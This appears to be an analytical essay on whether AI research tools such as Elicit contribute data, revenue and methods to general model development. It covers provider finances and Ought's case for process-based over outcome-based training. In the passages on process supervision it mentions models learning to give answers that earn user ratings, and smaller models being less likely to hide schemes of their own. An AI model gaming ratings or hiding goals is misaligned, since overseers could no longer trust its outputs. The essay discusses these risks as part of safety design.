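Synthetic tasks are a better substitute for scientists' questions than for their objections. A paper describes a finished project, often without the dead ends, and it contains no corrections of the current model's mistakes. The biologist's session shows one of those mistakes, but a developer can find many others by grading the model's answers to synthetic tasks.

#### Automatically checked tasks

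For mathematics and programming, a developer can produce unlimited problems and score every attempt for little more than the cost of computing. Experiments by Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues suggest that training on such problems improves many general skills. Research logs would have to outperform this cheap and plentiful alternative, even though the logs' labels are much less reliable.

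Usage logs are more likely to help with open-ended work. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, models trained with a checking program scored 30 to 35 on AlpacaEval, and another model trained on 46 times as many checked questions did no better. A model trained on conversation prompts with a reward model scored 61. A literature review also has no single right answer, so logs might add something that checked problems can't. But the conversation prompts came from a public dataset, so this gain didn't require private logs.

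#### Hired experts and the developer's own staff

Developers can hire specialists to write the kind of corrections that logs contain, for a few hundred dollars per correction. Logs of the same quality would mostly save money for a developer with billions to spend, but they could add capability that a small developer would otherwise not get because it can't afford the specialists.

A developer's own scientists may be the closest substitute for expert users. They bring real problems, know when the model is wrong, and can report months later whether an experiment worked. The company can also keep the data and ask them why they rejected an answer. Anthropic has announced a life sciences research group with its own laboratory, which could supply this data for some parts of biology. But a few dozen employees can't cover every field, so outside users would still matter most in specialised areas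 where the company has no staff and experts are hard to hire.

Research usage data probably adds little in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, where plenty of other training data could serve instead. It could add more for rare scientific work, but gains there are the least likely to show up on general tests.

### An experiment to measure it

A developer could measure the contribution of research usage data by training several versions of a model on different research material, starting each from the same checkpoint and giving each the same amount of training.

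| Version | Research material |
|---|---|
| A | Scientists' questions and their corrections |
| B | The same questions without the corrections |
| C | Synthetic questions on the same topics and of similar difficulty |
| D | None, with more of the other training data instead |

Comparing A with B measures the value of the corrections, and comparing B with C measures the value of real questions over invented ones. Comparing C with D shows whether research training of any kind helps. If A beats D but only equals C, the research material helped but the logs weren't needed.

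The developer should choose the tests in advance and include mathematics, programming and everyday requests as well as research. Experts should grade the research answers without knowing which version wrote them. The training data for versions C and D must also exclude anything that came indirectly from the logs, such as synthetic questions written by a model trained on the logs.

Chance differences between training runs would make small effects hard to detect. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, scores from repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of one to two points on the general mathematics test. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the developer would need about 18 runs of each version, or 36 in total, to measure the difference between two versions to within a standard error of half a point. Those 36 runs would use less than 1,000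 hours of processor time at the scale of Yin and colleagues' experiments, and nearly a million hours at the scale of DR Tulu's final run.

Outsiders could run versions B, C and D on a small model because Shao and colleagues have released their training code and data, including the users' questions. Version A requires scientists' follow-up messages and permission to train on them, so in practice only a company that runs a research tool could test it.

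## How far research tools pay for general model development

A research tool can help pay for a general model even if its logs are never used in training. How much the model's developer receives depends on who runs the tool. A developer that sells subscriptions to its own tool keeps the full price, while an independent operator pays the developer only for access to the model. An operator that runs an open model on its own servers may pay the developer nothing.

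### What the tools and the providers earn

Literature tools are far smaller businesses than the companies whose models they use. Consensus, a search engine for scientific papers, said in 2024 that it was on pace for $1.5 million in annual revenue and had 12,000 paying users, according to Verdict. AIM Research's *AI-Powered Startup Consensus Secures $11.5M to Democratize Scientific Knowledge* put the revenue figure at nearly $2 million. Consensus has probably grown since then. SignalBase reports that it now serves millions of people and has raised another $30 million, in a round that Toolradar's *Consensus* dates to May 2026.

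GetLatka, a website that lists company revenues, puts Elicit's revenue at $2.1 million in September 2025. That figure is doubtful because the same page lists Elicit as never having raised outside money, while the company profile *Elicit* lists $33 million of investment, including a $22 million round in February 2025.

Contracts with drug companies could be worth much more than individual subscriptions. Elicit says it has had more than 500 conversations with leading pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers, but it doesn't say what any resulting contracts are worth. AlphaSense, which searches financial and market documents, gives an idea of what corporate customers will pay for research. Sacra's *AlphaSense* estimates that the company had $700 million in recurring revenue in June 2026 and charges $10,000 to $20,000 a year per user. A drug company that bought 500 seats at $15,000 each would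 pay $7.5 million a year, over three times the revenue that GetLatka reports for Elicit.

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish them before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September 2026. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that annualised revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, had reached $81 billion by 31 October.

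OpenAI's figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg the company's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI declined to comment. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion and that the company projected $70 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth over the following weeks.

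| Company | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion in July–September 2026; $81 billion annualised at 31 October | Company filing; quarterly figure unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion in July–September 2026 | Unnamed person, via Bloomberg |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion annualised, October and November 2026 | Unnamed source via Reuters for October; EconoTimes for November |
| AlphaSense | $700 million recurring, June 2026 | Sacra, estimate |
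| Elicit | $2.1 million, September 2025 | GetLatka, unconfirmed |
| Consensus | $1.5 million to nearly $2 million annualised, 2024 | Company statement for the lower figure; AIM Research for the higher |

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, so comparisons between their figures are only approximate. Both earn so much more than a literature tool that the choice of method hardly affects that comparison.

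### What one tool sends to a provider

A literature tool that earned $10 million a year, several times what Elicit reportedly earned, and spent 30% of it on model access would pay providers $3 million a year. If all of that went to one provider, it would be 0.0037% of Anthropic's annualised revenue or 0.006% of OpenAI's. A thousand such tools would supply less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue.

The 30% is an assumption, and falling prices could quickly reduce it. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A tool that moved the same work to Opus 5.5 would pay $1.8 million instead of $3 million. But a young company can spend its investors' money on model access, so its payments may be larger than its revenue suggests. Elicit's $22 million funding round was about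 ten times its reported yearly revenue.

Revenue from subscriptions to a provider's own tools is harder to attribute to research, since a biologist may use the same account for manuscripts and holiday plans. Messages on advanced science make up roughly 0.05% of ChatGPT's traffic. If revenue were proportional to messages, they would account for about $25 million of OpenAI's $50 billion in annual revenue. But scientists may pay more than the average user, and much of OpenAI's income comes from outside ChatGPT subscriptions, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

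Academic discounts keep this income down. If each of the 10,000 heads of research groups in Anthropic's offer bought one premium seat at $15 a month, Anthropic would earn $1.8 million a year.

### Free tools

Prism earned nothing directly at its launch, and OpenAI paid for the computing power behind every request. It could still make money for OpenAI by persuading people to subscribe to ChatGPT. If a free user cost $1 a month to serve and a new subscriber brought in $10 a month after costs, about one user in ten would have to subscribe because of Prism for it to break even.

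That target would be hard to reach. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and scientists who already subscribed before trying Prism wouldn't count toward the target. OpenAI could also gain training data from users whose settings allowed it, but that data wouldn't pay for processors.

A free research tool leaves its owner with slightly less money for training until it brings in subscribers or investors. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent up to $640 million on free use of Claude in the first half of 2026, about 7% of its computing bill.

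### How much of a dollar reaches training

A provider's revenue also has to cover the cost of serving customers and selling its models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. This left 66 cents for everything else, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. Computing for training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion, or 36 cents per dollar of revenue.

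By that measure, about $1.1 million of the literature tool's $3 million pays for training and research computing. That amount would cover Anthropic's spending on the same things for about 48 minutes.

This is average funding, which spreads the company's spending evenly over its revenue. It can be badly misleading about cause and effect. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion and spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal computing. Only 2 cents of each dollar earned remained after the costs of serving and selling, so investors must have paid for nearly all of this computing. Average funding would imply that each customer's dollar paid for $1.03 of it.

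Marginal funding is the amount of training that would disappear if the tool's payments did. If *T*(*R*) is what the provider spends on training when its revenue is *R*, and the tool pays it *r*, then

$$\text{marginal funding} = T(R) - T(R - r)$$

The money from one literature tool probably makes close to no difference to general model development at a provider as rich as Anthropic. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. Interest came to more than $1 billion in half a year, and at that rate Anthropic earns the tool's yearly $3 million in about 13 hours.

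Anthropic also buys most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused, so losing one customer would not shrink next month's training run. It might not reduce revenue either, because Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, and another customer could take the literature tool's place. Or Anthropic could use the freed processors for training, since all its work runs on a shared pool, which would slightly increase training in the short run.

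Extra demand can also be expensive to meet. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that it mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If the literature tool's requests ran on the short-notice capacity, each dollar it paid would leave less than the average 66 cents.

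#### When revenue does matter

Total revenue is still important. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, while its revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026 was about $21 billion. Very roughly, customers have funded two thirds of its spending so far.

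Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its cash and IPO proceeds would cover about a quarter of that, and customers will have to pay for much of the rest. A provider that expected lower revenue would presumably order fewer processors. Revenue from a single literature tool can't change such a plan, but revenue from an entire market might.

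OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported that a source put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion. With $10 billion of revenue, that implies costs of about $20.9 billion, so revenue covered slightly less than half. Losing revenue is therefore harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but $3 million is less than OpenAI spends in 20 minutes.

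### Investment that follows demand

Revenue can also attract investment worth more than the revenue itself. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold $79.4 billion of new shares to the public and another $26 billion to seven technology companies, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That valuation was about 18.5 times Anthropic's annualised revenue.

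If investors valued the literature tool's $3 million in revenue the same way, it would add about $56 million to Anthropic's value. Anthropic receives only the part of that increase that corresponds to the new shares it sells. Those shares were about 7% of the company, so the tool would have raised the proceeds by about $3.9 million. The tool's revenue leaves about $2 million a year after the costs of serving and selling, so on these assumptions the extra investment equals almost two years of that surplus.

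Investors don't price each customer this way. They pay so much per dollar of revenue because they expect revenue to keep growing, and a small literature tool gives them little reason to expect that. News about revenue affects what they will pay. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after it disclosed financial details. But The Paypers reports a further cut after a general fall in technology shares, which was unrelated to how many scientists use Claude.

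Some of the money would also have arrived anyway. Google's $10 billion purchase partly fulfilled an earlier agreement, and several of the seven companies sell Anthropic chips or cloud services, so they have their own reasons to want it to expand. A company that already has $132 billion can train the same model without another $3.9 million from investors, just as it can without another $3 million from a customer.

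A successful research tool could still influence investors more than its revenue alone would, if they saw its success as evidence of a large future market. For example, a new drug found with a provider's model might persuade them, even if the laboratory had used a free account.

### Coding

Coding tools, which scientists also use, bring in far more money than literature tools. Anthropic's early focus on coding helped it steadily win business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which gives revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The Paypers and *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* both name Claude Code as a driver of this growth, and PYMNTS reports that *The Wall Street Journal* partly credits the tool for Anthropic's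 lead over OpenAI in sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to office work as well as software.

If half of Anthropic's annualised revenue comes from coding, and scientists writing research code account for 1% of that half, they would pay the company about $405 million a year, 135 times as much as the literature tool. Even at 0.1%, they would pay about $40 million, roughly ten times the reported revenue of Elicit and Consensus combined. The biologist may therefore contribute more revenue towards Anthropic's next model by having Claude Code analyse her growth curves than by asking a literature tool about dormant bacteria.

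Coding as a whole also has a much larger marginal effect. If Anthropic had lost half its revenue and half its serving and sales costs in the first half of 2026, it would have had about $5.4 billion left. That is less than it spent on training, research and internal computing, not counting researchers' pay. It could have drawn on its cash for a while, but investors would probably not have valued it at $1.5 trillion. So customers who wanted help with programming have paid for a substantial part of a general model that also summarises papers and drafts letters.

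## The argument that a research tool can stay separate from general models

The literature tool Elicit began as a project of Ought, a non-profit laboratory that wanted AI to help people reason well. Ought accepted that its tool might speed up general AI development a little. But it argued that a tool could still develop differently from the rest of the field if its makers trained it on reasoning steps that people can check, instead of on scores for its final results. AI would then improve at questions whose answers nobody can measure soon, such as what a policy will do over 30 years, and not only at persuading people or keeping them watching videos.

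### Training on steps or on results

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) explains the idea through a small literature review, on whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person.

An outcome-based system for this review could be a single network that takes the question and writes an answer. Training would adjust the whole network to raise its answers' scores, which could come from users' ratings. Its parts could do anything that raised the score, and nobody would need to understand them.

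A process-based system would follow the steps a careful person might take. It would clarify the question and search for papers. It would then check whether each paper's participants resembled the person asking, whether the study was a randomised trial or an analysis of several such trials, and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It would discard the papers that failed and summarise the rest. If none were left, it would broaden the question and search again. Developers would train each step separately, on human demonstrations or corrections of that step.

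A step can also contain smaller steps. In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, Ought broke down the question of whether a study was double-blind. One part is whether the participants were blinded. That depends on whether there was a placebo, which depends on whether any paragraph mentions one. A small model can answer the last question, and a person can check the answer by reading one paragraph.

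Ought expected most real systems to fall between the two types. For example, a system might follow fixed steps but learn to write search queries that lead to final answers people rate highly.

Ought sees two advantages in process-based training. It works where results arrive too late or cost too much to collect, as with long-term forecasts and policy. It also gives the model no final score to exploit. If the model isn't trained on the biologist's thumbs-ups, it can't learn to give answers just to earn them. It might still learn to please the people who grade the steps, but a false claim about one paragraph is easier to catch than a false conclusion drawn from 40 papers.

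*Thoughts on process based supervision* uses the term more narrowly, to mean a way to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour, and says that Ought's version rests on different premises. Either version could make a system safer without stopping anyone from training another model on that system's records.

### Ought's concession and its reply

In April 2022 Ought posted an account of how it expected Elicit to do good. A commenter asked whether the tool would speed up research on AI capabilities (what AI systems can do) more than research on AI safety, and whether it would strengthen careless companies and militaries. Ought answered that it expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, even if it made a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities". Ought thought the tool would lead to more and better thinking about those risks and move machine learning towards designs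 that are easier to make safe.

Ought replied that the commenter's worry assumes Elicit is very useful, and that a tool that useful should help safety researchers too. Ought also said it would favour more altruistic people when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and would watch for misuse. It planned to concentrate on safety research, though it admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well. It said it would be surprised if Elicit did much to advance capabilities compared with organisations that pursue them on purpose.

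The claim that benefits and harms grow together is plausible, but it doesn't show which is larger. If a tool of usefulness *u* brings a safety benefit of *bu* and a harm of *hu*, its net effect is

$$\text{net effect} = (b - h)\,u$$

If *b* = 1 and *h* = 2, making the tool ten times as useful also multiplies the net loss by ten. Ought's reply therefore depends on its other measures, which are supposed to raise *b* relative to *h* by choosing who uses the tool and which kinds of research it supports best.

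### Objections on the forums

One commenter in the question-and-answer session doubted that anyone could confine a tool for good reasoning to good purposes. The commenter wasn't very worried about people misusing a chess program, but thought "high-quality reasoning" was almost the most general aim a tool could have, and that somebody could use such a tool to plan military robots. Ought replied that tools built for a purpose usually serve it better than tools built for something else, and that Ought could monitor and restrict use.

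The argument is stronger for a tool that only finds papers than for the one Ought planned to build. Ought's roadmap described Elicit growing from a literature review tool into a general-purpose reasoning assistant for any task that involves evidence, arguments, plans or decisions. The closer Elicit came to that goal, the less its purpose would distinguish it from a general model.

Another dispute was about whether a process-based system would stay process-based. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes a system in which one component rejects a change proposed by another if the change would raise the final score but make the system harder to understand. A commenter asked why an operator would install such a rule, since the operator would face strong pressure to train everything together for the best result.

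Ought had already conceded much of this. It wrote that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure, and that systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. Researchers call this pattern the bitter lesson. Ought still hoped that better methods for supervising steps would reduce the pressure to train end to end, and that people would switch to these methods for the most important uses if early advanced AI caused trouble.

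The same commenter also suggested that systems made of parts might survive because they cost less. A robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many other products could share the expense of training both. This is a good economic argument for modular systems, but it gives little support to keeping a research tool separate from general models, because the shared parts are themselves general models.

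A third commenter questioned whether a system of understandable steps is easier to predict. A human-written program with thousands of lines can fail in ways nobody foresees, so people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the desired outcome. This seems right for very complicated procedures, but in the iron review a reader can at least see which study the system excluded and why.

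Someone also asked what Ought thought of the view that researchers should stop publishing all capabilities work. Another reader thought that view was too absolute, but that people should presume such work harmful unless there is a good reason for it. By that standard, Ought would have to show that Elicit's benefits outweigh its contribution to capabilities, not just that both are growing.

### Choosing the users

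Ought's measures on access concern what people do with the tool's answers. They don't address what a model provider could learn from the sessions.

Suppose an operator limits its research tool to AI safety researchers, and the provider of the underlying model may train on their traffic. One researcher asks whether a method for detecting deception works on large models. The tool says yes and cites two papers. She objects that both tested only small models. Her correction could teach the provider's next model to check what a study tested before generalising from it, as could the biologist's objection about *E. coli*. An engineer trying to make models more capable could use that skill just as well, even without access to the original tool.

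Restricting access reduces the number of sessions, and a few hundred users might produce too few to matter. But careful, expert users also make each session more useful for training, and corrections are much easier to collect when they are common in the logs. An operator that selects for good judgement could therefore get unusually good training data. The operator needs contracts or technical barriers to keep that data away from general models, whoever its users are.

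Selecting users does nothing about money either, since the provider earns the same from a safety researcher's request as from anyone else's.

### Records that are easy to check

The step-by-step design may even make the records more useful for training a general model. Suppose the iron review covers 40 papers and asks three questions about each. The log contains 120 judgements, and a well-designed tool links each one to the passage it relied on. A thumbs-up on the final summary would give a trainer one label for all 120. If the user checks one judgement in ten and corrects the wrong ones, the trainer gets 12 labels, each attached to a particular step and passage.

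Evidence from mathematics suggests that labels of this kind work well. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final result alone. Feedback on each step led to significantly better performance, even when the researchers judged models only by their final answers. Such training can therefore improve a model's answers as well as make its reasoning easier to follow.

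*Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* also compares the two methods, and it distinguishes errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning, which are harder to detect. The distinction matters in a literature review too, because a summary of iron trials can reach the right conclusion while misreading half of them.

Neither result shows that a research tool's logs would have the same effect. It's usually clear whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct, while two competent reviewers can disagree about a trial's risk of bias. Improvement on research tasks may also carry over poorly to other tasks. And the valuable part of the log is the steps that a knowledgeable person checked, because much of the rest is text that the provider's own model wrote and could generate again.

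Ought also wanted other developers to adopt its methods, which is hard to achieve while staying separate from them. In the question-and-answer session, it said Elicit should prove that a better way of solving complex tasks exists, so that others would copy it out of self-interest. It named researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in working on the idea. If developers of general models adopted a safer way of training, Ought would succeed, but what it learned from building a research tool would also go into those models.

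### From non-profit project to company

In 2022 Ought pointed out that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product. It said that research and product work sometimes conflicted, and that making good choices would probably be harder as a for-profit company.

Ought spun Elicit off the following year. Ought (2023) says that an independent board, made up of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to sell the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The board considered the sale the best way to fund the mission. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake and may resume its activities if Elicit returns profits to investors.

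The board also wrote that it may be important to keep AI as good at helping people answer hard questions as technology allows. An operator with that aim will struggle to avoid the strongest general models.

Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 and about 10,000 that August. When it announced the spin-off, it reported more than 200,000 researchers a month, including some at OpenAI. By February 2025 the figure was over 400,000. Some of the OpenAI users may have worked on safety, but no company can closely judge how altruistic 400,000 people are. Elicit planned to use the $22 million it raised that February, at a valuation of $100 million, to expand beyond academic research and become the standard tool for evidence-based decisions across industries.

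The models behind Elicit also changed. Ought had argued that if a task is broken into parts, smaller models can handle each part, and that smaller models are less likely to hide a scheme of their own. In November 2025, three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Elicit announced that its paid plans now ran on it. In Elicit's own tests, Opus was significantly better than rival models at extracting data and less likely to make things up in reports. Times Higher Education's *Beyond search* describes Elicit as using different versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of the research process. Elicit still divides the work into parts, but large general models now do at least some of it.

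In August 2026 Elicit launched a research agent that draws on patents, clinical trials and company data as well as papers. Elicit (2026) says it trains models on BioDecisionBench, its own benchmark of decisions in the drug industry. Elicit covered 76.7% of the benchmark's key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. This is weak evidence of an advantage, since Elicit wrote the test and trained models on it. But the training does show that a research company can try to improve its models with constructed problems, which need not include customers' sessions.

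In September Elicit turned its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills that the agent can use, so the user decides less of the procedure in advance. This change doesn't necessarily contradict Ought's design, which allowed a system to choose its own steps. Elicit still promises a record of its methods and a citation for each sentence.

### Research inside a general assistant

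Since July 2026, paying users have been able to call Elicit from inside Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The biologist can ask ChatGPT a question, have Elicit search for evidence, and read the cited answer in the chat. The conversation is then stored in her ChatGPT account. A promise by Elicit never to train on her work wouldn't bind OpenAI.

General assistants can also search and synthesise the literature on their own, through research modes such as OpenAI's Deep Research. In these cases there is no separate tool, and the same company runs the interface, keeps the usage log and trains the model. The company also has good reason to train research skills together with other skills, because training on search alone made Tencent's model worse on most general tests.

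These are the main arrangements:

| How the biologist does her review | Who might train a general model on her session | Who earns money from her |
|---|---|---|
| Research mode in ChatGPT, personal account | OpenAI, unless she opts out | OpenAI, if she pays |
| Elicit called from ChatGPT, personal account | OpenAI, unless she opts out | Elicit, and OpenAI if she pays for ChatGPT |
| Elicit's own site, enterprise account | Nobody, if Elicit and its model providers keep to their default terms | Elicit and its model providers |
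| Open model on her laboratory's server | Nobody outside the laboratory | Possibly no AI developer |

### Later defences

As a company, Elicit has continued to defend its approach. In an October 2023 essay, it said its two main contributions to AI safety were better reasoning in the world and progress on supervising steps. A 2024 essay argued for "alignment windfalls", safer designs that also bring immediate commercial value. If such designs exist, an operator needn't choose between safety and income. This partly answers the objection about pressure to train end to end, but the commercial value also gives developers of general models a reason to copy the designs.

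In January 2025 Elicit argued that reinforcement learning might improve language models for now but couldn't deliver safe intelligence in the long term. Evidence since then has been mixed. Shao and colleagues substantially improved a small model's literature reviews by using reinforcement learning with rewards for finished reports. This shows that the method can work for the kind of work Elicit does, but not that it is safe. Elicit's founders still defend readable reasoning, and in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Radically Better Reasoning* they discuss why it may yet beat "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read.

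The defence has also become more urgent. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from a letter to investors, gives a median date of perhaps 2030 for when leading laboratories would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AIs. If that's roughly right, people have only a few years to build tools that help them judge what to do about it. A short timeline also makes speeding up general models more harmful, so it strengthens the critics' case as well.

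*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more general case for AI tools that help people find out what is true. It discusses ways to advance these abilities ahead of other AI abilities, and offers guidelines for avoiding projects that the bitter lesson or commercial interests would make redundant. A set of steps for reading trials may be worth little once the next general model reads them equally well unaided. A company may also soon build a profitable tool whether or not a charity funds it.

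If general developers would soon have built the same research features, Elicit did less good than its users' praise suggests, but it also did less to speed up AI. Defenders can't fairly credit Elicit with the benefits while treating the harms as inevitable, nor can critics do the reverse. Both need to compare the world with the tool to the world without it, which is difficult to predict because ideas developed for one purpose often serve others.

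### Conditions for separation

A research tool can depend on a general model without contributing to the next one. For its data to stay separate, every company that receives a session, including the provider of any assistant through which the user reached the tool, has to keep it out of general training. The restriction also has to cover material derived from sessions, such as synthetic questions based on users' complaints, and still apply if the company is sold. Elicit's promise to enterprise customers partly meets these conditions, but it can't cover copies that users make in other products.

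Financial separation is a stricter standard, because even a payment too small to change what a provider trains still helps fund that provider. An operator avoids this entirely only if it runs an open model on its own hardware or pays a company that doesn't develop general models.

The operator would also have to keep any new training methods secret. That might prevent developers of general models from using them, but it would defeat Ought's purpose if the methods made AI safer.

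Ought's more modest claim, that a research tool can do more for safety than for capabilities, could hold even if all of these barriers are imperfect, but supporting it requires measuring the difference. An operator could give the tool to randomly chosen safety and capabilities teams and compare their progress with that of similar teams without it. The operator would then also have to count whatever general models gained from the tool's data, revenue and methods, and decide how much progress in safety is worth a given gain in capabilities.
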